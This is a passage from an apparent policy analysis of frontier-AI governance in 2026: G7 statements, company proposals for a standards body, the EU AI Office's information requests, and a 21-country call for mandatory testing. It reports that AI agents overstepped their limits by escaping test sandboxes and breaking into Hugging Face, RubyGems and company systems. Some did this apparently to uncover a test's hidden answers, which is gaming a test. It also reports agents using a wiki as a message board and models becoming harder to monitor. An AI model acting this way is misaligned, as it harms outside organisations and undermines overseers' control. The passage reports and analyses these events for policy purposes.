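In the same statement, the leaders, including Trump, called on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions". That call appears in a paragraph about energy, food and fertiliser after the conflict in the Gulf, so it gives Europeans no real argument about access to Claude.

Macron's account in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026) goes much further. He described a platform on which a number of democracies would "jointly establish common standards" for frontier models and share what they learn about security. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon," he told reporters, adding that ministers would finalise the work in September. The two adopted texts that deal with AI, the growth statement and the leaders' text on children online, do not mention such a platform.

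He was probably not inventing it, since Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also described a "coalescing" around a forum, though he said democracies would work together "to ultimately see if there's a way" to set standards. Together with Gomez's "we need something", this looks like an oral agreement to keep talking about a platform. G7 officials negotiate the written texts for months, and the lunch took place on the final day, so there was hardly time to write down anything new. An oral agreement also spared everyone from settling the wording, so Macron could speak of jointly made standards and Lehane could tell reporters that the US would lead without either having to correct the other.

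#### The pledge on "impartial evaluations"

One adopted text seems to contain a stronger commitment. Bitter, writing for the G7 Research Group, reports unanimous support for shared data and for "impartial evaluations and common standards" in assessing AI models, and presents this as part of the leaders' cooperation on frontier AI. If this account were correct, the G7 would have endorsed something close to an external audit.

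The words come from the G7 leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors. Bitter's quotation leaves out the end of the sentence, "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The sentence is about what chatbots and recommendation systems do to children. In it, the leaders observe that science and policy benefit from shared data and impartial evaluations, which isn't quite a pledge. Two sentences later, they promise to work with others "to support this research and evaluations".

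The text could still apply to frontier models, because teenagers use ChatGPT and an impartial study of its effect on them would need some access to it. Researchers would test whether the model encourages self-harm or compulsive use, not whether it can break into a hospital's computers. The adopted wording on frontier models doesn't support Bitter's argument that Evian made up in substance for having fewer digital commitments than earlier summits, though on children it perhaps did.

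#### What the ministers had agreed in May

The most useful statement on testing came nearly three weeks before the lunch, in a declaration that the G7 digital ministers issued at their meeting in Paris on 29 May (G7 (2026)). The ministers recognised that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They praised the revised questionnaire under the voluntary Hiroshima code, and promised to start discussions with the OECD and the international network of government testing institutes on making "AI risk assessment frameworks" easier to understand and compare.

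Any shared system of checks depends on comparable results. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary Californian model from earlier sections, reports that Heron is in the second of three tiers for cyber offence, and a rival reports that its own model is in the third of five. An official can't tell which is more dangerous without knowing which tests each company ran and what score moves a model up a tier. The AI Office also couldn't accept an American test result in place of a European one until somebody had shown that both measure the same thing.

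The ministers promised only to begin talks on this, and tied them to "promoting innovation and driving adoption". Their wording was also cautious. Kraus (2025) had found in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" did not appear in the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI. The ministers' declaration uses the word only in connection with children online. The part on advanced models refers to "secure" AI, a term the Trump administration is more willing to endorse.

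### How a standards body could work

In the month after the lunch the three leading companies' proposals became more concrete. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared them by the existing bodies they resemble:

| Proposal | Existing model | Who would run it | How it could hold back a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A US federal agency | Block a release, from the agency's first day |
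| Hassabis | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers | A body funded mostly by industry, under federal oversight | Review models voluntarily at first; later, keep those that fail out of the US market |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | An international forum led by the US | Withhold models and markets from those who break the rules |

Hassabis gave the most detail in a short essay on 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The new body would first choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A model that scored above a certain level would count as "Frontier-class" and its maker as a "Frontier Lab". Everybody else, including start-ups and universities with weaker models, would be exempt. Benchmark scores measure danger more directly than the AI Act's compute threshold does, but they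 give no early warning.

A Frontier Lab would then give the body its new model up to 30 days before release. Testers, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The national laboratories would help write the first tests. Later the body should build its own tests and keep them secret, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer.

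Heron, due to launch on 1 March, would go to the testers by 30 January. During the voluntary phase, its developer could still launch it even if the testers found in February that it helps beginners attack hospitals, and would have to explain the decision only to the press and its customers. Under the mandatory phase that Hassabis wants to "quickly follow", Heron could not go on sale in the US until it passed the tests. That requirement would in effect be a licensing system, and much stricter than the AI Act.

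Hassabis's proposal would protect Americans first, because his rule covers release in the US market. On the essay's wording, a developer whose model had failed the test might still offer it in Germany. The AI Office would then need its own evidence, and nothing in the essay requires the American body to share its results. Passing the test would not change a developer's duties under the AI Act unless the EU chose to accept the American test. Hassabis hopes that other countries will build shared standards on the American ones, but he says little about what those countries would be allowed to change.

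European governments would want to know who sits on the board. Hassabis mentions independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but no foreign governments. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) described a similar sequence, in which laws in California, New York and Illinois prepare the way for a national standard, which then prepares the way for a global framework led by the US. Europeans would be invited in at the last stage, after most of the choices had been made, which is close to what Mensch feared.

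In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and her co-writers granted that Altman's forum would be better than every country improvising alone. But they called for an international agency instead, because they argued that AI is too important to leave to a few companies or a few powerful states. The UN already provides an international venue. In July it brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A UN agency would have a much better claim than Altman's forum to speak for everyone, but it would have to persuade the American government to let its inspectors into American laboratories, and Washington has resisted far milder agreements.

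The Trump administration showed some interest in Hassabis's version. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described feedback from officials as "very positive" and said he wanted the body operating before the end of the year. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after his essay that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA and developed with Bessent's involvement. The accord that Trump and the companies signed in September was weaker because it relies on auditors that each company hires itself.

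### What would make a standard binding

Brookings urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer, provided that governments and civil society took part and the resulting standards were enforceable. It argued that a voluntary standard "is only a suggestion". It also wanted the standards to cover how companies treat competitors and customers, as well as technical safety, and cited two financial bodies as evidence that international standards can be effective.

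The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no founding treaty and cannot impose fines. Its members examine one another's laws, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere then check payments from a listed country more closely or refuse them, and that country's government usually changes its laws to get off the list.

The pressure works because the countries that draw up the list control banks that everyone else needs. In frontier AI, the US controls most of what other countries need, so a European country that ignored a common standard could lose access to American models, which is roughly what Altman proposed in July. Europeans would have no similar hold over Washington. Even in finance, the task force has been lenient with the US. Its evaluators rated the country non-compliant in 2016 on identifying the real owners of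 companies, but the US never appeared on a list. The task force also judges governments, whereas an AI standard has to change the behaviour of about five companies. The penalty available to Europeans against a company is exclusion from their market, which the AI Act already allows.

Brookings' other example is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which agrees on how much capital banks must hold against losses. National authorities then write those rules into law and enforce them. Central bank governors founded the committee in 1974. Brookings mistakenly credits the G7 leaders with creating it after the 2008 financial crisis, which actually led to the committee's third set of rules, Basel III.

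A Basel-style agreement on AI would resemble what Macron described, with democracies setting the standard together and each applying it at home. It would suit the EU, where the AI Office could use an agreed test as its measure of "state of the art" evaluation under Article 55. But the Basel banking rules become binding because every large country already has a supervisor that can close a bank, and the US has no such supervisor for AI. Until Congress creates one, the AI standard would be binding in Europe but only advisory in the US.

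Bank capital is also much easier to measure. Under Basel III a bank needs core capital worth at least 4.5 percent of its assets, with riskier assets counted more heavily. A bank with €200 billion of assets on that measure needs €9 billion, and a supervisor in any country can check the sum. Nobody has an equivalent unit for how much a model helps a hacker. Regulators took years to agree on the percentage and phase it in, while the executives at Evian were talking about one to five years in total. Transatlantic coordination has also been a problem for Basel, as it would be for AI standards. The EU has twice postponed its new rules on banks' trading risks, most recently to January 2027, because American regulators had not adopted theirs.

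Carney's comparison with the Financial Stability Board is the least ambitious and probably the most accurate. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and relies on its members to carry out its recommendations. In August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers about the cyber risks of frontier models and called on authorities to support "safe and responsible model release", but he had no power to order tests. A similar forum for AI could still be useful, because it could give twenty governments the same information about a new model in the same week. In June the Commission had nobody to tell it whether Fable was dangerous.

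China belongs to all three of these financial bodies. They are effective partly because they include nearly every large market, so a bank can't escape the rules by moving. The forum discussed at Evian would be for democracies, and several people at the table liked it partly because it would keep China behind. A Chinese laboratory would have little reason to submit its models for testing unless it wanted to sell them in the member countries. If it published a model's weights, people in those countries could download them without the forum's approval. Bitter also thought China's absence left the G7's claim to universal legitimacy unresolved.

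### Why the companies want common rules

The executives may well mean what they say about danger. Hassabis writes that the industry is in an intense race and that progress is outrunning understanding. A shared rule would help with that, because a company that holds back its model for a month of extra tests loses customers to a rival that doesn't, unless the rival has to wait too. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law, but a body under government oversight could arrange a slowdown, and Hassabis lists coordinating one among its possible tasks.

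The companies also stand to gain a lot of money from a single international standard. Brookings compares their wish for one with their campaign against conflicting state laws in the US, because in both cases different rules break up one large market. Suppose Heron's makers expect to sell it for 180 days before a better model replaces it, and American, European and Japanese authorities each want to test it for 30 days, one after the other. Heron would reach its last market 60 days later than with a single shared test, and lose a third of its commercial life there.

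By June they also had a newer reason. The administration had just taken Anthropic's best models off the market within hours, and that summer it also intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company with a certificate from a recognised body could argue that officials should leave its product alone. Lehane told reporters that standards could be a "pathway" to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". European governments and OpenAI both wanted such a pathway, the governments for their hospitals and banks and the company for its sales.

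They overlap less on who could comply with the rules. Axios noted that certification would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for the three big laboratories. Vance had raised the same worry in Paris, that regulation would protect incumbents. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models answers part of this, but a company such as Mistral would have to pass certification for the first time just as its models became good enough to compete.

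When the executives asked for a written standard for testing frontier models, the EU already had one in its Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed. The code calls for outside evaluators and reports to the AI Office. None of the three companies is reported to have suggested at Evian that other countries adopt it. Doing so in front of Trump would have been bad diplomacy, and it would have meant building on rules from a regulator that can fine them. They could hope instead for an American body that they would largely fund and whose first tests they would help design.

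## The AI Office's first demands to OpenAI, Anthropic and others

The AI Office first used its new powers over frontier companies in late August 2026, sending formal requests for information to developers in the US, Europe and Asia. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The Office's questions to the two companies led to a dispute over whether the AI Act covers a model that causes harm before it goes on sale.

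### The summer's incidents

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it believed was closed. Agents running on two of the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that they were looking for the hidden answers to the test. METR investigated in August and concluded that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. One of the models was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. But OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), attributed "the broadest confirmed role" to a research model that the company used only internally, a detail that became important in the legal dispute.

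On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during tests, Fortune (2026) reported.

More cases came out in September. Google said that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a security test, apparently because it mistook them for part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Then researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language, in May. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the sequence.

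### Who received a request, and when

Sources give different dates for the first requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September. That can't be right for the first requests, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, had already described them to Euractiv by then.

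Most reports, including *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), put the number of recipients at more than 30. According to Euractiv, these were the companies asked about copyright, and the Commission chose them because they had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The questions on safety and security went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Virkkunen did not say how many, but there are far fewer than 30 such developers.

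It is less clear when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. In August Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some. On 11 September the Commission said it was in close contact with both companies but would not say whether either had received a formal request. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen confirmed requests to both on 9 October, and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that several Chinese companies also had to answer. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the two companies' requests to October. The August letters probably went mainly to developers that had told the Office little, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably received theirs in September or early October, after the Office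 had read the information they had volunteered. The Commission has not published the letters, so an August date for the two companies is still possible.

### What the Office asked

In its safety questions, the Office asked how developers protect their models and buildings so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. According to Constantin, it also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The other safety questions covered how much access outside testers get, what companies do with the testers' recommendations, and how companies monitor the use of a model after release. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

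The question about recommendations is perhaps the most useful. Suppose outside testers report that Heron, the imaginary Californian model, helps beginners break into hospital computers. The developer's model report might truthfully state only that outsiders tested it. Through a request for information, the AI Office can find out which version they tested, what they advised and whether anyone at the company acted on the advice.

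### What a "simple" request requires

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", but remarks that they were less simple than that suggests. The term is used in EU competition law, where the Commission can ask for information in two ways. A company may leave a simple request unanswered, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. If the Commission adopts a formal decision demanding the information, the company must answer and can face a daily penalty until it does. The company can also challenge such a decision in court.

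Article 91 of the AI Act does not make this distinction, and The Next Web reported that a company can be fined just for refusing a request. Euractiv reported that if a company doesn't respond, the Commission sends a second request, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. Both accounts can be right if the Commission sends the second request by choice and not because the law requires it.

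A false or incomplete reply to the first letter is riskier than a late one, because it already exposes the company to the full fine. A company that misses the first deadline will probably get another letter.

### Why voluntary disclosure was not enough

The AI Office prefers to settle matters through technical dialogues with providers, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". Both companies had handed over documents on the incidents without a formal demand. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Office judged those documents insufficient and then sent its requests.

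The Commission has not publicly explained what was missing, but its follow-up questions in November give a good indication. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These are mostly basic questions, and since the Office still had to ask how often models had escaped, it either had no full count or did not trust the one it had.

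The AI Office had some reason for distrust. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and Regnier said incident reports "are not just a tick-box." Soares reports that the Commission says OpenAI never filed the required report on the RubyGems attack. OpenAI did file one on the Graz wiki, but Regnier refused to say when it arrived, and Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before confirming the episode publicly.

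OpenAI may have a defence for some of these delays. The Act counts an event as a serious incident only if it leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Leaving messages on a wiki is much less serious than that. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue the same about breaking into a service that distributes software to programmers around the world.

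### The threat of a recall

On 11 September, the day the RubyGems attack became public, a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand safeguards and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

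A recall would do little about incidents like these. The Commission cannot withdraw OpenAI's internal research model from the market because OpenAI never sold it there. It could try to withdraw Sol or a Claude model, but European customers would lose a product because of an accident in a Californian test, and a court would ask why that was necessary. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also reply that it has fixed the fault or moved on to another model. Pandit would rather know which powers could prevent the next incident. He wants regulators to specify the safeguards they might require, possibly including a ban on internet access until the developer has solved the problem.

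### Whether the Act covers a test

The companies' strongest argument is Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business, even for free. The argument is consistent with the Act's exclusion of research models, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, and with its definition of a provider in Springlex (2025), which covers only a developer that places its model on the market.

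According to *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less certain, telling Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that applying its powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

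A second exemption, Article 2(6), covers models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of scientific research and development. OpenAI could cite it for the internal research model, but if that model also helped engineers write code for ChatGPT, research was not its only purpose.

The Commission relies on the duty to manage risk throughout a model's life, which it told Soares runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports that view, since it covers risks from a model's development. The Act's recitals also call for evaluations before a model first goes on the market, which would make little sense if the duties began only at launch.

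An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower theory, that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

If Heron escaped from a test in January, weeks before its launch on 1 March, and damaged a server in Lyon, the AI Office could act at once on the official's theory, because the harm reached the EU. The Act's text gives this theory little support. Its criterion is whether the developer has supplied the model in the EU, and breaking into a French server is not supplying it. Article 2(8) does keep testing "in real world conditions" within the Act, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and Heron's escape was unplanned.

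On 1 March the developer becomes Heron's provider, and its risk assessment has to cover risks from Heron's development. If the developer conceals the escape from the AI Office or launches Heron without dealing with the cause, it breaks Article 55. So the Commission is right that a provider must address failures that happened before launch, but that duty doesn't by itself give the Commission power over a model that hasn't been launched.

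#### Which model escaped

The exemption in Article 2(8) may apply differently to OpenAI's two models. If Sol was already on sale in the EU in July, the exemption did not cover the test, because it ends when a model reaches the market. The internal research model looks exempt unless OpenAI built it by further developing a model already on sale, in which case the Commission would count it as part of the older model's lifecycle. The AI Office has good reason to ask OpenAI how it built the research model, because only OpenAI knows.

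Andrš argues that the Act may also reach models that a company never releases. The best support is a recital under which the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it serves "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. By implication, the duties might apply if a laboratory depended on an unreleased model to build its products, as the large laboratories increasingly do. But a recital can only help to interpret the law's articles, so it cannot impose a duty that an article rules out.

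Based on the wording, Scannell's argument is better for a model that has never been on the EU market, but the Commission's is better for one already on sale.

The Commission may not need to win the argument about tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also provide other models, and by signing the Code they promised to manage the risk of losing control of a model. If a company's test environment failed and its staff did not notice in time, the Commission could treat that as evidence that the company's safeguards for its products are inadequate. Similarly, Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

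A case about continuing practice would also avoid a timing problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, just before the Commission could impose fines. The duties already existed, but OpenAI could object to being fined for something that happened before fines were available. That objection would not apply to weak safeguards that OpenAI still had in September.

The requests have a firm legal basis, whatever a court decides about tests, because the Office can't judge whether a provider is complying without knowing which models escaped.

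### How the companies and Washington responded

OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated, at least formally. According to 黃, Regnier confirmed on 25 November that each had answered both requests it had received, the second one the day before. He would not disclose how many incidents they had reported. Neither company has publicly said whether it will rely on the research exemptions. They have a reason to wait, because they would be claiming that their tests are outside the law just after those tests had harmed somebody.

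In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea. The Commission's spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, although the AI Office was still trying to find out what had happened. Virkkunen suspected that some of the executives' warnings were marketing, but told dpa that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

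The US government has not publicly objected to the requests. It opposes international AI rules because it thinks they hold back innovation, and Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). But American authorities were asking the same companies similar questions. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*), and the state sued the company in November.

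Washington would have found it awkward to call the European questions discriminatory while its own agency was asking for the same kind of documents. Washington might react differently to a large fine, given how Trump responded to the fines on Google.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It has not found either company in breach of the Act or fined anyone.

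### Supervising California from Brussels

The AI Office depends heavily on the companies for information. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems in May, and the public learned of it in September from outside researchers. If the researchers had not published, the Office might never have known which report to ask for. In an open letter, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain warned EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The think tanks want the EU to be able to check those declarations, such as how much computing power a company uses and how its models score in evaluations.

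According to the European Commission, the Office has asked its scientific panel for advice, and the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control and becoming harder to monitor. The panel can help the Office ask better questions, but the Office still relies on the companies to answer them.

The Office is also at a legal disadvantage to American authorities. California can investigate what OpenAI did in its own laboratory without proving that a model was on the European market. The AI Act has its weakest legal force in the months before a launch, and the summer's incidents suggest that this period can be dangerous for people outside the company too.

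Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which would let officials see a failed test without waiting for the company's account of it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, agrees that the Office needs access but doubts that access is enough, because the companies themselves still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of those decisions, so that companies would have to disclose the choices behind their safety claims. The Act allows the Commission to demand access to a model for an evaluation, but not to station staff permanently at a company's offices. The teams Hungary proposes would therefore need the companies' consent, and the US government would probably question their presence.

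## The call by 21 countries for mandatory testing

In September 2026, while the AI Office was still trying to find out how models had got out of company tests, governments called for mandatory testing of frontier models before launch. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started the initiative with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which is dated 21 September. The Dutch government published it the next day, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries that day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

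Støre had explained his reasons a few days earlier, telling the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced (*KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). He then texted other leaders. Carney answered within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in," according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

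| | Countries on the list at launch |
|---|---|
| EU members | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Other European countries and Türkiye | Iceland, Moldova, Norway, Türkiye |
| Elsewhere | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates |

The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. The launch list included only two G7 countries, Canada and Germany, and no permanent members of the UN Security Council.

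### Mandatory tests by qualified outsiders

The leaders first ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They say the evaluators should be qualified and have enough access to assess the risks.

It isn't fully clear what the leaders mean by "mandatory" testing. A company's protocol can bind its own engineers, but only a law can make it an offence to launch an untested model. The leaders don't say who should pass such a law or what should happen to a model that does badly. Most of them probably wanted legal duties, but a company could endorse their wording and change very little.

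Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and the Code of Practice already cover much of this request, and the code's risk tiers must include safety margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The main addition would be outside evaluation without exceptions. The developer of Heron, the imaginary Californian model, could no longer skip the evaluation by citing a shortage of evaluators, and Meta, which did not sign the Code, would need one too. If the EU wrote the leaders' request into the AI Act, both companies would have to wait for an available evaluator, perhaps for as long as under a licensing system with too few officials. The requirement still wouldn't be licensing, because a developer could launch even after a bad result.

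The leaders also use the word "deployment", whereas the AI Act refers to placing a model on the EU market. A company may deploy a model internally, for instance to write code, months before selling it. The leaders don't define "deployment", but if they meant to include internal use, their request would cover the period in which the Act is weakest.

More testing would have done little to prevent the incidents the leaders cite, because the best-known escapes happened during companies' tests. Rules for the test environment would have been more relevant. A safety protocol could include such rules, but the leaders ask only for tests and evaluators.

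### Common standards and shared incident reports

The second request is that governments and regional organisations develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and that countries in every region have access to expertise and evaluations they can trust.

The AI Act does not oblige the AI Office to pass a provider's incident report on to Canada or Kenya. If Heron escaped from a test and damaged a server in Lyon, officials in Ottawa might learn of it from the press, although the same weakness could threaten a hospital in Toronto. The EU could fix this without amending the Act, because Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have signed agreements to protect it. But as more governments receive the reports, companies will worry more about leaks of trade secrets or of security flaws they have not yet repaired, and they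 may report as little as the law allows.

Work on common standards had begun well before the call. Computer Weekly reported that the governments that met in Seoul in 2024 promised to develop compatible safety tests. A network of public testing institutes has since run joint exercises. In the third, the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

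The call's promise to countries in every region has no equivalent in the AI Act, which protects the EU's own market. The promise may matter more to Kenya and South Africa than anything else in the call, since neither is likely to build its own testing institute for frontier models soon.

### An international institution

Third, the leaders ask UN members to build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution. It would set standards, make it possible for outsiders to check whether developers and governments do what they say they do, and bring states together when a model crossed a "capability threshold".

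The EU has no equivalent of the last of these, since crossing the AI Act's compute threshold leads to a notification but doesn't require governments to meet. Under the leaders' plan, states might meet if Heron proved able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. They might agree on a joint warning or ask the developer to delay the launch. But the leaders give the institution no power to forbid the launch, so Heron could go on sale before the delegates met.

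The institution could later license models if states gave it a veto over releases, or it could remain an inspector like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which leaves reactor licensing to national authorities. The call names no thresholds, deadline or budget. The governments that met in Seoul had promised to agree on common thresholds, but more than two years later the leaders making the call had none to cite.

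### The missing signatures

Neither France nor Britain appears to have publicly explained why it did not sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported on 23 September that France had not signed "for now" and that its AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. It warned against reading the missing signature as opposition to the principle.

The warning is sensible, because France was pressing for international rules that same week. It had called the Security Council meeting on AI, and Macron had discussed regulation with Carney on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, the French islands off Newfoundland. In November France gathered support for a text of its own, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The most likely explanation is that Macron wanted to lead an initiative rather than join a Nordic one, though he has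 not said so.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the call that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. That may explain why Britain did not sign, since joining a call that Washington dislikes could make it harder to win American support for an agreement. Britain was willing to work with the signatories. In November it agreed to cooperate with Norway on AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also issued a joint statement with Germany, reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, on understanding the risks of advanced AI.

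Japan and India have not publicly explained their absence either. China's absence from a call for a UN institution is a little surprising, since it does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The reason for the American absence is clear.

### The Security Council session

On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Security Council. Dario Amodei said that AI, if managed badly, could be a risk "to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman said that people could "lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Amodei asked countries to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. These requests are close to the signatories'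 own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to draft the EU's Code of Practice, warned the Council about AI that acts outside human control, which he thought no country could contain alone (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026).

The US rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with a "new global governance structure". He offered allies a share in the technology's benefits instead. Trump had called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026).

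The case for the American position is stronger than Trump's phrase suggests. Inspectors who verify a frontier model need access to the systems a thief would most like to see. A UN institution would presumably include China, whose laboratories Anthropic accuses of copying its models. Most of the governments voting on its standards would have no frontier developer of their own, so they would lose little if the rules were slow or badly designed. But people outside America also bear the risks. When OpenAI's agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, people in Graz had no say in how the company ran its tests.

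Kratsios also rejected more than the signatories had asked for. They did not call for a pause, and their first two requests do not require a new global body. The US could have agreed to shared incident reports while still opposing such a body.

Washington is willing to discuss the dangers of AI with China, its main rival. On 20 September, American and Chinese economic officials talked about a channel for raising concerns about AI, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put the fear of catastrophic risks at the top of the two leaders' agenda. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company, such a channel could help officials find out within hours whether it was an accident. But the channel would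 involve no testing, and Europeans would hear about an incident only if one of the two governments chose to tell them.

### What the signatories can do without Washington

The call is not binding, even on the governments that signed it, so its effect depends mostly on whether they turn it into domestic law. A testing duty in the EU, Canada and Australia would cover markets that no large American developer wants to lose. If all three accepted the same evaluation, a company would have to pay for it only once. The signatories could also pool their testers, which would help the smaller countries most.

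These countries' laws would still not apply inside a Californian laboratory. The US government could also forbid a developer from admitting foreign evaluators, as its June order in effect did for Anthropic's newest models.

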